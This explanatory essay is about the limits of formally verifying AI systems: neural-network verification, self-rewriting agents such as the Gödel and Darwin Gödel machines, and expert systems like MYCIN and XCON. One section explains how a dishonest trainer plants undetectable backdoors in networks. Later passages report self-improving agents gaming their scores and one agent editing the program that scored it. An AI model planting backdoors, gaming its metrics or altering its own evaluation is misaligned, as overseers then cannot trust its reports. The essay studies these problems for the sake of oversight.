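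A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could run the judge on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. A network that takes only five 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them each second would need about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

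Their more practical proposal is a filter, similar to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a default that passes, so the combined system provably satisfies the judge. This works well when the judge is simple. For example, if a network should output a probability, the filter can change 1.2 to 1. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input, which may not exist, since an aircraft on a collision course cannot safely do nothing. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, but its judge, like the guard for a self-driving car, would have to be another trained network.

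The halting problem applies again to agents, because they call a model repeatedly until it signals the task is finished. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests a counter that forces the agent into a final state. It mentions limits of about 2⁸⁰ steps and 2⁵ = 32 final states, few enough for specialists to analyse each one. At a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would take 38 million years, so the cap would hardly restrict an agent, but it would not make the agent practical to check either. The judge also examines one output at a time, so an agent could still do harm through a series of individually acceptable actions.

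The construction therefore works for useful systems only where someone can write the judge, and the title's claim to "resolve" the problem holds only in principle. Melo and colleagues write that making alignment decidable does not solve it. Their argument supports limiting how long systems run and which outputs they can release. It gives little support to a ban on opaque components, because a neural network with a filter meets the construction's requirements just as well as a readable program.

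### Why networks are expensive to check

A network with frozen weights and a fixed input size is a finite calculation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying it. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units called ReLUs, where ReLU(*x*) is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is simple, but a verifier has to analyze many of them together.

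Bound propagation, the way of verifying a network that takes the least computation, computes a range for each part of the network and combines the ranges. The result can be correct but useless. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is always 0. If *x* is between −1 and 1, each ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives the difference a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*.

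Better methods keep some of that information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. The difference is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2, which halves the range. The slope of the lower line matters, since a slope of 0 would have left the upper limit at 1.

Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If *x* is at least 0, both terms equal *x*, and if *x* is below 0, both terms are 0, so the difference is always 0. A verifier has to do this only for undecided units, whose input could be positive or negative within the range it is checking. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *n* of them can require 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. With 300 undecided units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

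Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. They showed that deciding whether any permitted input makes a ReLU network violate a requirement is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

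Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

If *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, no part of the condition holds and the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one part holds, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative and the result is 1. The network adds the results for all *n* conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the total *n*. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

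The construction must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, which would satisfy every three-part condition at once. Katz and colleagues describe extra units for this purpose, but these still allow 0.5. A small change fixes this, and the result still holds. For *x* between 0 and 1, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) equals 0 only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be 0 for every variable excludes every value in between.

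Katz and colleagues also built a verifier that postpones splitting until necessary. They tried it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes of a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One requirement was that the "clear of conflict" score stay below a set threshold when another aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks in a total of about four and a half days and ran out of time on the other four. It made about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases.

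### How large a network verifiers can handle

Progress since then has been rapid. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave 13 tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. The problems included 186 checks on the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes per check, and three tools completed all 186. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by combining straight-line bounds with case splitting on graphics processors.

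A network's parameter count (the number of adjustable values, mostly weights) is a poor guide on its own to what people can verify. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner solved all 18 of its problems, which involved changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The winner solved only 61.5% of 200 problems on two transformers that classify images, which have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. Transformers are also harder to bound, because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

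A tool called ACT reported solving all 200 transformer problems. The people who proposed those problems had removed nearly every one with a known violation, so a tool that wrongly approved everything could have got the same score. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other problems. Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the deployed network rounds them.

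Most of the image problems also concern only whether a network's classification of one particular picture stays the same under small changes to that picture. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a different photograph or show that the original classification was correct.

Little can yet be proved about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word fragment after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 lowered the share of samples certified from 54% to 40% and eliminated false certificates in the 450 cases they tried. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the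 method never issues a false certificate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The difficulty of checking networks matters more when someone wants the check to fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network with a secret backdoor. Anyone who pays the company for help can make tiny changes to an application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, and the network will approve it.

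One version uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a part to the network that checks the application's least important digits for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a bank that only submits applications and observes the decisions cannot find an application on which the altered network differs from the original. This version works for any model, but the guarantee does not cover a bank that inspects the weights.

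Goldwasser and colleagues construct stronger backdoors for two simple kinds of network. In one, the training method draws random numbers that define a set of features, then learns how to combine them. The company secretly draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, but follows the rest of the method faithfully on the bank's own data. Even with every weight and all the training data, the bank cannot efficiently tell the network from an honestly trained one. Doing so would require solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also use to build encryption. The other construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique (a group of points that are all linked to each other, hidden among many points linked at random).

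These assumptions are standard in cryptography, but nobody has proved them, and a proof would settle P versus NP. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, so brute force might still expose a backdoor in a small network. Nobody has shown that the stronger constructions extend to large transformers.

The result limits verifiers as well as tests. In the backdoored network, every input has a nearby input that changes the decision, so a sound verifier can never certify that the decision is stable over changes of that size. If an efficient, sound verifier often certified honestly trained networks of the same kind, its verdicts could be used to tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out under its cryptographic assumptions. Such a verifier must therefore nearly always fail to certify honest networks too.

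The theorem applies only to a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, and it gives no reason to think that honest training creates such backdoors by accident. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training program. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than training, and that the proof does not help a bank that also relies on the company to design the training. Weaker remedies are unreliable, because further training leaves the signature backdoor in place and adding random noise to each application works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

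Requiring systems to be built from readable parts would make this trick harder, because the pattern is hidden among many random numbers that nobody has to justify individually. Evidence that an opaque network is safe may have to include who chose the data, the training program and the random numbers. A completed proof about a program or a network, by contrast, holds no matter who made it.

### Worst cases and real requirements

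Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to how long a typical check takes. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from logic puzzles in much the way Katz and colleagues described, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all 100. But α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, even though researchers had trained the networks specifically to be easy to verify, which tends to lower accuracy. When they widened one of these networks, the share of unfinished checks rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Widening made no difference for a similar network trained to withstand larger changes to its images. At present, the only way to find out how long such a check takes is to run it.

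Theory also cannot determine whether a specification is right. In Katz and colleagues' aircraft study, one requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. People who examined them judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which had not been "clear of conflict". In another violation, a network's advice differed from the table of correct advice it was meant to reproduce. This was a real fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The verifier reported both kinds of violation in the same way, and people who understood aircraft had to determine which was a fault.

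## Programs that change themselves

A proof or a test result applies to a program as it was when someone checked it. The simplest way to keep the result valid is to forbid later changes. This restriction is separate from a ban on opaque components and has its own drawbacks. A program that cannot change cannot correct its mistakes or adapt to new surroundings, and somebody has to build every better version. Developers could avoid these drawbacks if they could check each change as thoroughly as the original program.

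### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility here usually means the total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be poor, and a proof searcher that runs beside it. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about its environment. The search works like this:

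1. The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. In a language with *K* instructions, a technique of *n* instructions has probability *K*<sup>−*n*</sup>, so shorter techniques get more time.
2. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least 2<sup>−*i*</sup>, for 2<sup>*i*</sup> times that probability in steps. If the language has two instructions, a three-instruction technique gets 2¹⁰/8 = 128 steps in phase 10, and a ten-instruction technique gets one.
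3. A technique can extend its proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains. It has no way to write an invalid line.
4. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite and calls a checking routine. The routine looks at whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a given moment has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the current program.
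5. If it is, and there is still time before that moment, the machine runs the rewrite. Otherwise the searcher clears the technique's work and tries the next one. Each new phase doubles the available time.

If the machine keeps its current program, it can continue searching for better rewrites, so it will not accept a small gain when waiting has a higher expected value. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. The theorem must also cover any further changes that the rewritten program would make.

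As problems get harder, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof technique, but that constant can be enormous. Suppose the language has only eight instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 8<sup>−20</sup>, so the searcher takes roughly 10¹⁸ steps for each step of the technique, or more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can avoid this slowdown by rewriting its own searcher, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

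Requiring proof also excludes good rewrites. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The argument, which is related to Rice's theorem, uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that demands proofs never accepts a false improvement, but it fails to accept infinitely many real ones. One reason is that proving an improvement requires proving that the old program fails, and no proof system can prove every case in which a program fails by running forever.

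The Gödel machine's proofs also do not show that a rewrite is safe. If the machine's utility function leaves out something people care about, it can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile. The machine can even replace its utility function, provided the old one ranks the replacement higher.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose a system acts only when its axioms, *T*, prove that the action is safe, and it can hand control to a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it must prove in general that the successor will do only what *T* proves safe, and that whatever *T* proves safe is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that *T* cannot prove the second claim. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

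Löb's theorem says that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* already proves *S*. It follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true".
2. Add "*S* is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that *T* does not prove *S*.
3. If *T* does not prove *S*, then adding "*S* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
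4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding "*S* is false" to *T* therefore causes a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *S*.

If *S* is "this action is safe", the original system can rely on the successor's proof only if it can prove the action safe itself. It would then have to check each of the successor's actions, which defeats the purpose of handing over. The obstacle does not stop every rewrite, because a system can often prove that a new subroutine gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, without assuming that everything *T* proves is true.

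The known repairs are partial. The original system can use stronger axioms than its successor, for example *T* plus the statement that whatever *T* proves is true. But each handover uses up one level of strength, so a system that starts with 100 levels can approve only 100 successors. Some constructions let the chain continue forever, but they can allow every generation to leave a required job undone because it can prove that a later one will do it, so the job never gets done. Methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements avoid the exact form of the obstacle, but their guarantees hold only in the long run.

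A simpler option is to leave the proof checker and the specification unchanged and let the system rewrite only the part that searches for actions and proofs. Trust in *T* then comes from the people who chose it, since *T* cannot prove its own soundness. This restricts the system much less than a ban on self-modification would.

### Tests instead of proofs

According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical checks. The best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is built around a language model with frozen weights. The model can change the Python code around it, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps.

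The machine starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a worse agent may lead to a better one.

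After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing parts of the design. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
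|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, rather than letting improved agents write them, the system still achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. It cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with $22,000 for the full system. Removing the archive, which lets the system return to earlier versions, reduced the gain far more. Nearly all the progress depended on this ability, which is usually recommended for safety.

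In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the machine sometimes optimised its score instead of the task the score was meant to measure.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the successor with the highest scores, which they designed to learn from comparisons. Before an agent edits itself, it can examine its own attempts at several tasks, or another agent's attempt at a task that the first agent failed. On 60 tasks from each benchmark, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on SWE-bench, a gain of six tasks, and from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot. An earlier successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 73.3% and 77.9% from the same starting points. Liu and colleagues used a different language model from Zhang and colleagues, so the gains are more comparable than the final scores.

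### What a ban would give up

These experiments suggest that freezing a system once it is in use sacrifices fairly little. Developers can run the whole search in a sandbox, choose the best agent and then forbid further changes. The frozen agent cannot discover further improvements, but it keeps those the search found. When Zhang and colleagues gave a newer language model to the agent that their machine had found on SWE-bench, the agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

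Developers give up more when self-modification is forbidden during development, and how much depends on the task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure that proposes improvements. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.710, but stayed at 0 when the improvement procedure was fixed. Part of this difference is superficial, since the starting agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, agents scored 0.372 with an editable procedure and 0.213 with a fixed one. When people adapted the fixed procedure of the original Darwin Gödel Machine to each task by hand, it scored 0.590 on the first task and 0.348 on the second, and neither result was significantly different from that of the fully editable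 system. In these cases, people could replace most of what self-modification contributed, so the main effect of a ban would be more work for them.

Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, argued that no amount of labour would be enough to build a general intelligence by hand. His examples of hand-built systems included software for Honda's ASIMO robot and a radio-show host that learned to avoid interrupting people. Such systems could have more than 80 hand-written modules, each of which depended on particular kinds of data from the others. This made it hard to add abilities that involve the whole system, such as deciding what to pay attention to or drawing analogies between subjects. Thórisson had spent a decade on a method for building larger systems by hand and judged the improvement to be at best linear. He concluded that a general intelligence would have to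 generate its own code and organise its own architecture, an approach he called constructivist AI.

Language models have since supported half of Thórisson's argument. They are far more general than any system people have assembled from hand-written modules, and nobody writes their contents by hand. But people still design their architecture, which repeats a few kinds of part many times, and an external training procedure sets their weights. The models did not need to construct themselves, and they remain general when their weights are frozen. The argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on learning than against a ban on self-modification.

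The distinction may matter less as AI does more of the work of building AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, though people still decided which systems to deploy.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of locked medical software traditionally had to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. Having to reapply discourages them from fixing a model whose accuracy is falling, for example because hospitals have bought new scanners.

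In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for an X-ray classifier might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 92% of tumours in images kept out of training. Using the classifier to look for a different disease would require a new application.

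The plan restricts how a model may change but not how it is designed, so it works for an opaque network as well as a readable program. Its weakness is that the regulator approves the test before anyone has seen the new model. Also, if each version may detect one percentage point fewer tumours than the one before it, ten acceptable updates can lower detection by ten points. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally approved prevents this accumulated loss. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials biocreep.

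Moser and colleagues prove that a series of updates can make a program worse even when each one raises its score. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one task but breaks its slow, correct solution to another. After five updates its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. The remedy is to repeat the test occasionally with a much longer time limit, though this makes testing slower.

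### What needs checking again

The work needed to check a change depends on what the original evidence relied on. A proof about the thermostat's ten-line guard doesn't rely on the network that chooses the temperature, so it still holds if the network changes every day. Evidence that the room is comfortable has to be collected again after each change, because comfort depends on the network. Some systems must submit a proof with every action or program, much as Linux requires its verifier to approve every eBPF program. Such a system also needs no new approval when it changes how it finds those actions or programs. In both cases, the system must be unable to change or bypass the guard or checker.

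Tests are more expensive to repeat after each change. Only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, so every new agent needed even this basic check. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. With so few tasks, chance typically shifts a score near 50% by six or seven points. Evaluators would need about 1,560 tasks for each version, at a cost of roughly $9,100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%. Repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring agent also favours lucky ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks that had guided the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark.

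Better scores on one kind of task can also hide losses on others. Liu and colleagues tested the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had improved on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It solved 13.3% of tasks, while the original agent solved 16.7%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends using tests that the system has not used for selection, checking that old abilities still work, storing each version separately and keeping a way to return to an earlier one. These precautions are sensible but work only for what someone can test. In 69% of the self-improving systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed, the check was an answer key or an automatic test, and few safety properties have either.

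Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a more careful process. Over eight days, their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, based on test results that the agent could not see. The final agent scored 0.778, against 0.749 for one that people had developed over two years. On separate programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent improved its measured result without a matching real improvement fell from 55% to 32%. This fall is encouraging, but nobody had selected for it, and the share could as easily have risen. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky score can cause a worse agent to be accepted, which then affects all later versions. They could not do enough runs to establish whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements.

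Reading the changes could reduce the testing needed, since an engineer who understands an edit can often tell what it might affect. AIDE² changes only ordinary code, yet Srikanth and colleagues found the resulting agents hard to interpret and could not tell which parts produced the gains. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, never changed a choice in later runs. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that even an agent whose language model is frozen can behave unpredictably if it can rewrite the code around the model.

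One of AIDE²'s accepted changes altered a test by adding code to stop a scoring program from crashing whenever a single case failed. The repair was harmless, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent had not exploited the fault. But the agent's code could affect the program that scored it, so a developer who relies on such scores has to recheck the scoring program as well as the agent.

The more often a system changes, the harder it is to judge its safety from long use. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a period without failures gives only even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. If a system rewrites itself every week in ways nobody can analyse, its users never have more than a week of evidence about the current version. That may be enough for a coding assistant whose work people review, but an aircraft controller would need either a fixed program or a proof that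 holds whatever the changing part does.

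## Expert systems as a test of hand-written knowledge

People who rewrite a program by hand also have to work out what each change affects. Expert systems, whose rules come from human specialists, provide the longest record of this work. They come close to what advocates of transparent AI ask for, since people chose every rule and can read it. Three well-documented examples are MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics; XCON, which checked orders for computers; and Cyc, whose builders wanted it to have common sense.

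### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on blood infections and, later, meningitis. It grew to about 500 rules. One of them applies when an organism's category is unknown but laboratory tests show that it is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The rule adds weak evidence, with a strength of 0.3, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A doctor could read this rule, disagree with it and ask for a different number.

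The 0.3 is a certainty factor, which measures how much a piece of evidence should raise belief in a conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second factor is multiplied by the difference between the first and 1, and the result is added to the first. Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. If the *Pseudomonas* rule then supported the same conclusion, the total would rise to 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.832. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

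*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

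| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases most judges accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Best of five faculty specialists | 62.5% | 5 |
| Average of the five | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that a readable rule base could match the specialists on this task, but not that it was better than them. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while the student failed to do so in three cases. The scores look low partly because the judges disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

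MYCIN still never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting, and Yu and colleagues (1979) listed its cost, its legal implications and whether doctors would accept it as open questions. A consultation could take half an hour of typing at a terminal, and hospitals had few electronic records that could have supplied the answers. The readability of the rules caused neither obstacle and, if anything, helped, because MYCIN could show a doctor the reasons for its advice.

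### Readable rules that do not stand alone

Reading a new rule was easier than predicting its effect. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the MYCIN project, reprints 1976 e-mails in which Jan Aikins, a team member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the existing rules work worse. The team had already met one such problem. Under the original formula, eight or nine supporting rules might raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored conclusions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, so one rule could cancel all the others. The team changed the formula in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave roughly 0.99.

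A better formula could not remove the underlying problem, which Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, traces to treating uncertain rules as if they were logical ones. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, whatever else is true and however anyone found out that they are parallel. Uncertain rules do not work like this. Suppose a homeowner's burglar alarm can also go off in an earthquake, and a small expert system has these rules:

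- A call from the first neighbour supports "the alarm went off" with strength 0.5, and a call from the second with strength 0.9.
- The alarm supports "there was a burglary" with strength 0.99.
- A radio report supports "there was an earthquake" with strength 0.9998, and an earthquake supports "the alarm went off" with strength 0.95.

Factors multiply along a chain of rules. If both neighbours call, support for the alarm is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and support for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, which is sensible. But if nobody calls and the radio reports an earthquake, the report alone makes the system almost certain of a burglary, with support of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94.

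Each rule looks reasonable, so someone checking them one at a time would probably approve them all. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not help, because an earthquake should lower the suspicion of burglary only if something had raised it. To get every case right, the engineers would need a separate rule for each combination of observations, and the number of rules would soon become unmanageable. The same method also counts the same evidence more than once. If radio, television and a newspaper each support a story with strength 0.6, their combined strength is 0.936, even when all three took the story from one source.

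MYCIN worked surprisingly well despite these faults. In 1979 two members of the team reran the ten meningitis cases with cruder certainty factors. Rounding every factor to the nearest fifth changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases and the treatment in none. Even when they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment changed in just three cases. The chapter suggests this was because one drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's success is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would work where small errors in belief change what someone should do.

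### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts for their VAX-11 computers from a long list, and a typical machine had about 90 components. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that did not work together. Technical editors checked every order by hand and could not keep up. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON, originally named R1, which took an order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and drew diagrams showing where everything went. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that DEC's manufacturing organisation had used XCON regularly since January 1980.

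DEC had already tried three times to automate the job with conventional programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attribute those failures partly to code that made it hard to see how the pieces interacted or to add new knowledge. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, more accurately and consistently than the editors had. DEC estimated that the system saved about $40 million a year by preventing mistakes, according to course notes from the University of Auckland. Development had taken more than 50 person-years by 1986, which even at $200,000 each would have cost about $10 million, or three months of the estimated savings.

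Keeping XCON correct took more and more work. The prototype had about 750 rules in 1980. Bobrow and colleagues put the number at roughly 3,500 in 1986. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put it at 6,200 a year later and estimated that about half the rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day.

Any kind of program would have needed much of this work. About half of the first 2,500 rules that DEC added covered new computer models or new tasks, such as laying out cables. The rest corrected or refined what the system already did.

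DEC's engineers had expected rules to be easy to maintain. Bobrow and colleagues give an example, simplified here: if the program is fitting modules into a box and has chosen which module to try, start checking whether there is panel space for a multiplexer. The wording is clear, but the rule's effect depends on other rules it doesn't mention, including those that set the program fitting modules and those that take over once it starts checking panel space. Correcting one rule could therefore mean redesigning a whole group.

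Soloway and colleagues, two of whom worked at DEC, found XCON's performance satisfactory but reported that the system was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), from outside DEC, wrote in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that maintaining XCON was "such a nightmare" that DEC designed a new rule language. They blamed rules whose purpose nobody had stated.

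Reading the rules also took training. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC then set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Only a small group of specialists could understand XCON, and even they found it harder to understand as it grew, so it fell far short of Boden's hope that explicit programs would stay under human control.

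A later system, built to configure AT&T's telephone equipment, suggests that the way DEC wrote its rules caused part of the trouble. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe how they wrote the product knowledge in a deliberately limited language. The language had no "not" and no full "or", which allowed a program to check the descriptions for contradictions efficiently. A typical rule concerned a shelf with seven slots shared by signal cards and monitoring cards. It limited the number of signal cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards, and it stayed true whatever the program was doing at the time.

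Product experts could read such statements with a little help, and often corrected them during reviews. For the first product, a manually prepared specification had usually taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. The new system could send a valid order at the push of a button. Wright and colleagues say the limited language caused no major problems. They built the system themselves and had no long maintenance record, so their account is weaker evidence than XCON's seven-year record. It is still a useful example of a restriction that made checking easier and gave up little that the task needed.

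### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because expert systems had no knowledge outside their specialities. He told of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that was given a description of a rusty old car and concluded that the car had measles. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that reference books leave out because readers already have it. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

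In an early demonstration of what he had in mind, a user asked for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc found one captioned "A man helping his daughter take her first step". People had written into Cyc that parents are happy when their children reach such milestones and that happy people smile, so it could find the picture through a chain of reasoning that anyone could follow from start to finish.

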